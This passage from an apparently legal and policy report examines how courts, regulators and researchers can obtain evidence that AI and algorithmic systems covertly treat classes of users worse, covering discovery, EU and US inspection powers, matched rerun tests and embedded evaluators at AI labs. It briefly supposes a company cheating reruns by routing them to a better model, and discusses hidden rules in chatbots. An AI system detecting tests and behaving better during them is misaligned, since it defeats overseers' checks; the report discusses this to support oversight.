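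In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She weighed privacy as one factor and thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected it enough. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had compared the chats to secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein replied that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. He also held that a court need not choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

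A sample like this would be very useful for proving covert differential treatment. A rule that affected 0.03% of conversations, Anthropic's estimate for the hidden limit in Fable 5, would appear in about 6,000 of the 20 million. A sample filtered by search terms would be much less useful, because an analyst wouldn't know in advance which words trigger a hidden rule and would need the unaffected conversations to calculate a rate.

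Steps that protect users' privacy can also remove the information that shows which class they belong to. If OpenAI deleted every reference to a person's country or employer, an analyst could not check whether either affected the answers. Plaintiffs in a discrimination case would need the company to replace each name with a random code but keep the user's phone model, subscription plan and experiment group, and a record of which model answered. Keeping more of these details, however, makes it easier to identify users.

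### Google's Project Bernanke

Court papers have also revealed a secret advantage that few outsiders could have measured. In 2020, Texas and other states sued Google over its advertising business. Google runs an exchange where websites auction advertising space, and a tool that bids there for advertisers. In April 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on an improperly redacted Google filing that confirmed the existence of Project Bernanke, which used data from past auctions to help Google's bidding tool win more often. An internal document put the project's expected revenue for 2013 at $230 million. Google acknowledged that it had not disclosed the details to the websites selling the space.

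The states' complaint explains how the scheme worked. In the exchange's auctions, the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Suppose two advertisers using Google's tool bid $10 and $8, and a rival tool bids $5. The website should receive $8. Under Bernanke, Google's tool withheld the $8 bid, so the website received only $5. The winning advertiser still paid $8, and the other $3 went into a pool. In a later auction, the rival might bid $5 against $4 from a Google customer. Google could use the pool to raise its customer's bid and win, although the rival had offered more. (These prices are invented, and leave out Google's fees.)

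The disadvantaged classes were websites that received less and advertisers who used rival tools. A website that was paid $5 had no way to know about the missing $8 bid. Some websites also gained in other auctions, because the pool could push the price up. Google denied wrongdoing and said its data was comparable to what other buying tools had.

Later rulings against Google don't settle whether Bernanke was unlawful. In April 2025, a federal judge in Virginia held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for the software websites use to sell advertising space, largely because it tied the two together. She rejected the claim that the networks through which advertisers buy space form a separate market. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange, partly through the way its buying tools placed bids. That finding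 concerned which exchange received the bids, rather than changes to the bids like those Bernanke made.

The public learned of Bernanke in 2021 because of a mistake. Protective orders keep many discovery documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents them at trial. Other victims of the same practice may therefore never see the strong proof that one plaintiff has obtained.

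### Disclosure in European courts

Most EU countries have nothing like American discovery. Claimants generally have to bring their own evidence. They can ask the court to order the other side to produce particular documents, but not to search its files for anything relevant.

EU law gives claimants more access to evidence for some claims. In competition cases, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask for categories of evidence, defined as narrowly as possible. The court then weighs the request against its cost and the company's interest in confidentiality. Consumer organisations that sue on behalf of many people have a similar right. In the old-phone case, such an organisation could use its matched tests to justify a request for the routing rule and the tickets about it, but probably not for every message the company's engineers had sent about old phones.

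New product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The rules compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help someone who lost money because of poor debt advice. The European Commission had proposed disclosure powers for claims about high-risk AI more generally, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

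European claimants can sometimes use American discovery instead. A US federal court may order a company in its district to provide evidence for a case abroad, even if the foreign court could not have done so. The judge can refuse or narrow the request. If the company behind the debt chatbot were headquartered in San Francisco, a German consumer group could ask a federal court there to order the company to hand over the analyst's ticket for use in a German case.

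## Regulators' powers to demand data and inspect systems

Many regulators can demand a company's files at the start of an inquiry, without accusing anyone, whereas a consumer group must first sue and usually survive a motion to dismiss. Which records a regulator can get depends on the law that covers the product, and few of these laws were written to address chatbots that give users unequal answers.

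### The Digital Services Act

The European Commission has its broadest powers over online services under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The strictest DSA rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can investigate these companies before it opens formal proceedings (Council of the European Union, 2022).

The European Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for a misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company up to 1% for not replying, and add a daily penalty until it does. Article 40 entitles the Commission and the national regulator where the company has its EU base to the data they need to check compliance.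 They can also demand an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it.

Under Article 69, inspectors can enter the company's offices, copy its records and question staff about its algorithms. If the company resists, national police can help. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, bring in outside experts and require the company to keep documents. An early retention order would prevent the routine deletion that destroys many logs.

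The DSA requires the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to non-discrimination and consumer protection, but it doesn't forbid them to give one class of users worse answers. They must consider regional and linguistic differences in the assessment and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. If a search engine served Estonian speakers badly, the Commission could fine the company up to 6% of turnover for failing to assess or reduce that risk. It might do so without ever establishing who caused the poor service or why.

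### Which AI services the DSA covers

In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. Claude and the separate Gemini app were outside the tier then. Other AI features, such as Grok within X or the AI summaries in Google Search, come under these rules because they are part of a designated service.

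It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question open. They point out that the decision doesn't seem to separate the two functions, and that chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess even if the designation covers only search.

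The Commission's explanation allows the broader reading. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Which reading applies affects what evidence regulators can get, because on the narrow one OpenAI could refuse to explain how it routes an ordinary conversation about debt.

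OpenAI has announced that companies will be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, and Article 39 of the DSA requires a public database of such advertisements. The database must list the main criteria used to target each advertisement at particular groups or exclude them. Anyone could then check whether a lender had explicitly excluded a class of users from seeing its offer, but the database would not show if an algorithm had learned to avoid the same people.

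### Inspection powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also applies to companies far too small for the DSA's strictest tier. It divides its inspection powers among several authorities.

| Authority | Whose system | What it can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Developers of high-risk systems | Documentation and the data used for training and testing | It needs them for its tasks |
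| The same authority (Article 74) | Developers of high-risk systems | Source code | It needs the code to assess compliance, and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| Equality body (Article 77) | Mainly high-risk systems | Documents, through the market surveillance authority | It needs them for its mandate |
| AI Office (Article 75a) | AI products built on their maker's own general-purpose model, or forming part of the largest platforms and search engines | Information, inspections, access to the system and preservation of records | Reasonable suspicion to open an investigation, though it can use many of the powers earlier |
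| AI Office (Articles 91 and 92) | Developers of general-purpose models | Documents, then access for its own evaluation | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |

In amendments that took effect in July 2026, the European Union gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for most AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise companies that rent a model from another developer, like the company behind the debt chatbot. They also remain responsible for most AI that banks use for their financial services.

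According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), enforcement of the rules already in effect began on 2 August 2026. But the duties for high-risk systems in hiring and credit start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority that asks for the file on a credit model may find that the developer has never had to compile one.

Under Article 74, an authority can demand source code only as a last resort, after meeting both of the conditions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Leaving code until last makes sense for a trained model, whose code reveals little about how it treats people, but less sense for a routing rule. One line of code could prove that the rule refers to old phones, yet the authority could spend months exhausting the alternatives before seeing it.

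*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A draft of its procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. With access to the infrastructure, the AI Office could examine the parts of the consumer app that API tests miss.

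Under a recital in the amendments, the European Commission may use information it obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. A company that had handed over damaging routing records in one inquiry would have little reason to let the Commission use them in another.

If the debt chatbot falls outside the high-risk rules, consumer and data protection authorities have more useful powers. EU law requires member states to let their consumer authorities make test purchases under a false identity in cross-border cases. Data protection authorities can demand access to personal data and to the equipment that processes it. Either authority could investigate the old-phone gap without showing that the chatbot was high-risk.

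### Demands by US agencies

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but doesn't require a lawsuit. The FTC only needs reason to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to a possible violation. The demand can cover documents, written answers and testimony. A company that objects can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and courts usually do so when it is relevant and not too vague. The FTC doesn't have this authority over banks.

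Reuters reported in December 2025 that the FTC had sent Instacart a demand about its pricing tool. Unlike the volunteers who had compared their grocery prices, the FTC could ask for the code that assigned shoppers to price groups.

A regulator's demand doesn't override legal privilege, so an agency that wanted Workday's bias tests would face much the same objection as the plaintiffs did. Privilege is narrower in EU competition cases, where companies can't claim it for advice from in-house lawyers, and the Commission would probably take the same approach under the DSA.

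The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for an industry study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and McKinsey, about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. Staff published early findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of them. These six companies' tools could use details such as a person's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts to adjust prices or offers, and the companies together had at least 250 clients.

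The FTC has to protect companies' confidential information, so staff illustrated the findings with invented examples. In one, a shopper profiled as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers first. The findings are good evidence that sellers could buy the technology, but they don't prove that any named shop charged parents more. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing before the study was complete. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman a few days later, and the agency soon ended its call for public comments early.

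### The Earnest settlement

State attorneys general can make similar demands under their own consumer laws. In July 2025 Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to assess applicants. Earnest did not admit the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

The state objected mainly to one input in the model for refinancing student loans, the rate at which former students of the applicant's college had defaulted on their loans. Two people with the same income and credit history could therefore get different results because they had attended different colleges. According to the state, this gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower approval rates and worse terms than white applicants.

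Until 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The state further alleged that Earnest had trained models on its employees' arbitrary decisions, had not tested the models for disparate impact and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

Most of this evidence had to come from inside the company. An applicant could not have learned from a rejection letter that the model used the college's default rate, and only Earnest's records could show that nobody had tested for its effect. The state announced the racial disparity without publishing the calculation behind it, so outsiders cannot judge how large the disparity was. US lenders generally may not ask student borrowers about their race, so an analyst would have to estimate each borrower's race.

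The green-card rule is better evidence of a deliberate choice than the default rate, because it explicitly excludes a group. A data scientist could have added the default rate just because it improved predictions. The state didn't need to establish whether the choice was deliberate, since it relied on disparate impact. A state bringing the same case now would have to rely more on its own law, because the CFPB has since removed disparate-impact claims from its credit discrimination rules.

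The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. This creates records that the state could not obtain in the first investigation because nobody had made them.

### The investigation of X's algorithm

X's recommendation algorithm chooses which posts each user sees. If it secretly favoured some political views, people who posted opposing ones would reach fewer readers and might never learn why. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how its design affected public debate.

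On 17 January 2025, the Commission demanded that X hand over internal documents about its algorithm and any recent changes to it by 15 February. It ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs so that officials could examine for themselves how posts spread and how X moderated them.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over other matters, including researchers' access to data. The following month it ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and widened the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. More than two years after opening proceedings, it had not published a finding on whether the algorithm favoured anyone.

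Now that X has changed its algorithm, preserved documents may describe the old system and why X replaced it, but investigators can't rerun that system on a disputed post unless X also saved the model and the data it used at the time. A preservation order should therefore cover working copies of the software as well as documents.

French prosecutors began examining X's algorithm in January 2025 after complaints, including one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and opened a criminal investigation that July. X refused to hand over its algorithm and data about users' posts. It called the investigation politically motivated and objected to the experts it believed would do the analysis. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. A search can secure emails and documents that a company refuses to hand over, but it may not secure a recommendation model that runs on servers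 in another country.

### Audits that the company pays for

Article 37 of the DSA also requires each of the largest services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. OpenAI's first audit is not due until about January 2028.

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. The Council of the European Union adopted safeguards against this. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and the same firm can't do the audits for more than ten years in a row. The auditor must also have access to all relevant data and premises. Financial audits still uncover errors even though companies pay for them, but the company chooses its auditor, and ten years is long enough to make one client very valuable.

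The audit's scope may be a bigger weakness than the fee. The auditor assesses whether the company met its duties under the DSA, such as carrying out a proper risk assessment. A company whose chatbot gave worse advice to owners of old phones could pass if neither the company nor the auditor had thought to compare them with other users. The Commission's audit rules allow experiments on algorithms, so an auditor could make that comparison, but would first have to choose which class of users to test.

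A negative audit opinion doesn't force a change either. The company has a month to set out its response, and may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative. The published version can omit confidential information. Even so, a negative opinion would be useful evidence that the company knew about a problem, because it couldn't later claim that nobody had warned it. The Commission can also appoint its own experts under Article 72 when it doubts an audit.

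### Staff, secrecy and politics

Inspection powers are of little use to an agency without staff who can read the code or analyse the logs. New York City's consumer agency checked 32 companies for compliance with the city's law on bias audits for hiring software and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies for a December 2025 report and identified at least 17 potential cases. These cases concerned the rules on audits and notices, and compliance with those rules should be easier to check than whether a language model contains a hidden trigger.

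The EU has tried to address the shortage. The Commission has a specialist centre for studying algorithms, and the AI Office can hire outside experts. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the office can also recover the full cost of its work from companies that broke the rules. But it can recover that money only after a successful investigation, and it still has to compete with AI companies for staff.

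Companies often object that their algorithms are trade secrets. This rarely stops a regulator from seeing them, but it can stop everyone else. An official might confirm that a router treats old phones differently without releasing the evidence that the phones' owners need to claim compensation. Companies argue that publication would help competitors and teach people how to evade safeguards. Redacted findings are a reasonable compromise if they state which class received worse treatment, by how much and over what period, all of which a regulator can disclose without publishing any code.

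Political pressure is harder to measure. In December 2025, soon after the fine on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. American officials accused him and others of pressing US companies to censor Americans, and European leaders replied that the EU was applying its own laws on its own territory. The Commission opened its Grok investigation a month later and designated ChatGPT in August 2026, so the pressure did not stop enforcement, though it could have affected its pace or the size of penalties. But investigations also take time because the cases are technically difficult and companies have rights of defence, so a slow investigation is weak evidence of political interference.

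### Rerunning real requests with one trait changed

Document review can show that a system distinguishes between classes of users without showing whether it disadvantages any of them. When Twitter (now X) published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, readers found labels for posts by Democrats, Republicans and Elon Musk. Engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company removed them the same day. Readers could not determine from the code whether the labels affected anyone's reach.

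A regulator could test whether a trait changes how an AI treats users by ordering the company to rerun real requests on its live system, changing only that trait. To check whether a debt chatbot treats people with old phones differently, for example, the company would run each of their questions twice, once with the true phone model and once with a new one, keeping the prompt, account history and software version the same. Unlike an outside tester, the regulator could draw the questions from ordinary traffic and change details that users can't edit. The test would also work if the system routes requests using a trained model that contains no readable rule.

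Suppose the company reruns 10,000 questions, each from a different user. In 1,500 cases, the chatbot leaves out the free repayment plan only when it receives the old phone model. In 800, it does so only when it receives the new one. All other pairs cancel out, so the gap is

(1,500 − 800) / 10,000 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

If the phone model had no effect, the standard error would be about

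√(1,500 + 800) / 10,000 ≈ 0.005, or half a point.

The gap is more than 14 times as large, so chance can't explain it.

Anthropic could have used the same method to measure the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 by rerunning the flagged requests with the limit switched off, which no outsider could do.

The regulator would also have to vary inputs that can stand in for the phone model, such as the app version, and prevent the reruns from having side effects, such as a credit check triggered by a test loan application.

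The legal basis for such an order is strongest for high-risk AI in the EU. Under Article 77, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system if the documents don't show whether a breach occurred. The AI Office's power to order access to AI systems and the Commission's power over algorithms under the DSA could plausibly support a rerun too, although neither mentions one. An FTC demand clearly covers existing records, but a company might dispute whether it has to create new ones by running an experiment.

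No regulator is publicly known to have compelled this kind of test on a commercial chatbot. US authorities have come closer in other areas. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to build alternatives to credit card lenders' scoring models. Some of these alternatives appeared to reduce disparities between groups while predicting about as well as the lenders' models. The examiners tested whether a fairer model was possible, but not how the live system responded when an individual applicant's traits were changed.

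Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta had to measure whether the people who saw housing advertisements differed by sex and estimated race from those eligible to see them. An outside reviewer checked the results. The measurements covered a live system, but they compared groups of real users instead of sending requests that differed only in one trait.

A company that runs its own test could also cheat. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could similarly send rerun requests to a better model. To catch this, the regulator should rerun some requests unchanged and compare the answers with those in the original logs, allowing for normal variation. It can also send the same questions from ordinary accounts without telling the company. EU market surveillance authorities can obtain products under a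 false identity, and the AI Office now has the same power.

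## Access for independent researchers and evaluators

Outside researchers can sometimes see a company's data without suing it or working for a regulator. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let a few chosen evaluators work in their offices. Everyone else has to test the product from outside, sometimes in breach of its terms of service.

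### Public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts, likes and view counts. Researchers ask the platform for it directly. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), both universities and nonprofit groups can apply. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU. The platform has to provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

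This right is more useful for studying social networks than chatbots. A researcher could use view counts to check whether posts by one party's supporters reach fewer people. But only the user and OpenAI can normally see a ChatGPT conversation, so public data will rarely reveal how ChatGPT treats its users.

### Non-public data

Article 40(4) covers data that the company does not publish. Only vetted researchers can get it, and they must be affiliated with a research organisation, such as a university, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A consumer group would usually need an academic partner.

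Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides whether researchers get access to the platform's data. Researchers can apply to that coordinator directly or through the one in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. If the deciding coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and how the researchers will access it.

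The procedure comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2025 and which took effect on 29 October 2025. The DSA itself sets the time limits for amendments.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the application and send a reasoned request, or explain the refusal | Coordinators | 80 working days, which they can extend if they give reasons |
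| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator where the platform is based | 15 days |
| Mediation, if the platform asks and the coordinator agrees | Both, with an independent mediator | Set case by case |
| Provide the data | Platform | A reasonable period, set in the request |

A disputed request can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, before mediation begins. Most of the work falls on the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, because Meta, X, TikTok and Google have their EU bases in Ireland, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply in their own country first because it expects so many applications.

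The platform may send the data to the researchers or let them analyse it in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system from which they can't copy the raw data. The platform can't restrict which analysis software they use.

### A sample request

Suppose, to take an invented case, that university researchers suspect ChatGPT's search feature of giving worse debt advice to people in Germany whose phones are set to Turkish, even when they ask in German. The old-phone chatbot wouldn't qualify for a request because its maker is far too small, but ChatGPT must meet the DSA's strictest duties from January 2027. The researchers could draft their request like this:

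| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Do answers to German-language debt questions leave out free debt counselling more often when the phone is set to Turkish than when it is set to German? |
| Systemic risk | Negative effects on non-discrimination and on consumer protection |
| Period | Four consecutive weeks, fixed before the researchers see any data |
| Sample | 3,000 randomly chosen users per group, with one question each, selected with the same list of German debt terms |
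| Data on the user and request | Question, time, app version, phone language as the system received it, subscription plan, age of account |
| Data on the response | Answer, whether ChatGPT searched the web, pages it found and cited, model, system prompt version, experiment group |
| Company tests | Results of any internal comparison of answers across language settings |
| Privacy | Random codes in place of account names, contact details removed from the text, analysis in a secure environment, and no published total for fewer than 20 people |

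The sample size depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. If 15% of answers to people with German-language phones leave out free counselling, the researchers need about 2,400 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 18% in the other group. Asking for 3,000 users per group allows for unusable answers and is still easy to defend as proportionate. Taking one question per user keeps a few heavy users from dominating the result.

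The link to a systemic risk is fairly strong, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include language and ethnic origin, and a phone's language setting can hint at its owner's origin. That also makes the language setting sensitive information, so it should stay inside the secure environment.

A company's own risk reports can help show that a data request is relevant to a risk. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the risk assessments and audits that companies have published under the DSA. If a company had named poor service to linguistic minorities as a risk, it would struggle to argue that a request for data on that risk was irrelevant. Companies should also publish catalogues of the data researchers can ask for, though researchers may request data that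 isn't listed.

### What the company could contest

A platform can ask for an amendment on two grounds. It may say it doesn't have the data, for example because it never recorded the phone's language or has already deleted the conversations. It may also object that access would seriously weaken the service's security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It then has to propose another way to give the researchers what they need. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial considerations can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal.

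OpenAI would probably object most strongly to revealing its system prompts. The researchers could instead accept a label for each version, such as "prompt A" or "prompt B". The labels would show whether people with Turkish-language phones received a different prompt more often, but not what instructions it contained.

Platforms and researchers could have a more basic dispute over the word "data", which neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms narrow the term to predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. If OpenAI supplied only the number of debt questions for each phone language, the researchers would have no answers to grade.

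The researchers could ask only for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, to avoid a dispute over whether OpenAI's designation covers more than search, but they might then miss part of the harm. If ChatGPT searches less often for people with Turkish-language phones, the worst answers may be the ones it wrote without searching. The researchers should at least ask how many of each group's debt questions ChatGPT answered with a search and how many without.

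Even full access to the data would leave the cause of a gap uncertain, because the two groups may ask different questions. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it isn't clear that they could make OpenAI rerun the questions with another language setting. They could run a matched test themselves and compare the gap they find with the one in OpenAI's data.

Some critics worry more about the coordinators than the platforms. *Data Access for Researchers*, from CELE, a Latin American centre for the study of free expression, criticises the coordinators' wide discretion and the grounds on which requests can fail. A public portal summarises every approved request, so researchers can at least learn which kinds have succeeded.

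### Article 40 in practice

The new procedure started slowly. By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing all of them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An application submitted on the first day would have reached the 80-day limit in late February. The Commission and several coordinators held the roundtable with the platforms to help launch the first data requests, which suggests that no researcher had yet received non-public data this way. Most applicants wanted data from social media companies. Their topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

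The Commission's enforcement has mostly concerned public data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how platforms have been restricting access in recent years, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on their content. The same restrictions affect researchers who want to measure unequal treatment.

The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping (using software to copy web pages), and that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rules, through burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable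 data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can still answer. AliExpress avoided a decision on this issue by making binding commitments, including on researchers' access to public data.

A researcher whose request is rejected can complain to the Commission or a coordinator, but the Commission doesn't rule on individual cases. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, therefore sued X. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give it public data on the German election, but later lifted the order on procedural grounds. A year later, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide public data on Hungary's election. These rulings are encouraging for researchers, but neither concerned the internal data that would reveal how an algorithm treats a class of users. Peers (2026) also notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law hasn't yet clarified whether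 private parties can enforce the DSA in court.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who can't use Article 40, or can't wait for it, may break a company's rules by running a good test. Many services forbid fake accounts, which rules out most simulated users. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users from extracting answers automatically, which is the practical way to collect thousands of them.

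When a company penalizes outside researchers, it usually closes their accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook cited its users' privacy and an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the agency replied that the agreement didn't prevent such research. A ban may stop a study halfway through, and the company can choose when to impose it.

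US researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Two rulings have reduced that risk. In 2020 a federal judge held that academics who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles would not violate the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. The following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the Act applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not to those who misuse information they are entitled to access.

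The risk is greater once a company has told a researcher to stop. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a start-up violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a warning letter and blocked it. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position, although the start-up was a commercial business and its case was decided before *Van Buren*.

Researchers can also be sued for breach of contract. The analytics company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't a computer crime, but it then lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and agreed to a judgment of $500,000. Researchers rarely cause that kind of commercial loss, but legal fees could end a small organisation's work even if it won the case.

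EU countries have their own computer crime laws, based on a 2013 directive. Under its recitals, breaking a service's terms should not by itself lead to criminal liability. The decision against X also supports researchers who collect public data from the largest services, but the DSA doesn't expressly protect someone who creates false accounts to test a chatbot.

In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies adopt two safe harbours. A legal one would commit a company not to sue people who evaluate its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical one would protect those people's accounts from suspension, and would use independent reviewers or an appeals process to stop others from abusing the exemption. The technical safe harbour matters more for tests of unequal treatment, because companies ban researchers far more often than they sue them.

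Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy is unlikely to cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives poorer people worse advice, because worse advice isn't a security flaw. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a broader safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour helps least with companies that want to conceal how they treat users.

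Until the law is clearer, testers can lower their legal risk. The consumer group in the old-phone case could use volunteers' own phones, have people type the questions, and leave the app's security measures alone. The test would be smaller and slower, but the company would have few grounds to object to how it was run.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions. The consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio are also evaluators.

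METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's first reports under this closer access show how much redaction matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see METR's conclusion and margin of error, but had to trust METR about much of the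 basis for the conclusion.

METR has some protection against misleading redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. So if Anthropic redacted the evidence of a rule that disadvantaged a class of users, readers could still learn that METR had reached a conclusion it couldn't fully support in public.

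*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that an accountant in that position could lawfully audit the company. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. It also publicly contradicted Anthropic, writing that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. That suggests METR is willing to disagree, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

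### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce, one of the four, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six assessors that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team publishes its own reports and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to Apollo's summary in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

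Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can see where any refusal left evidence missing.

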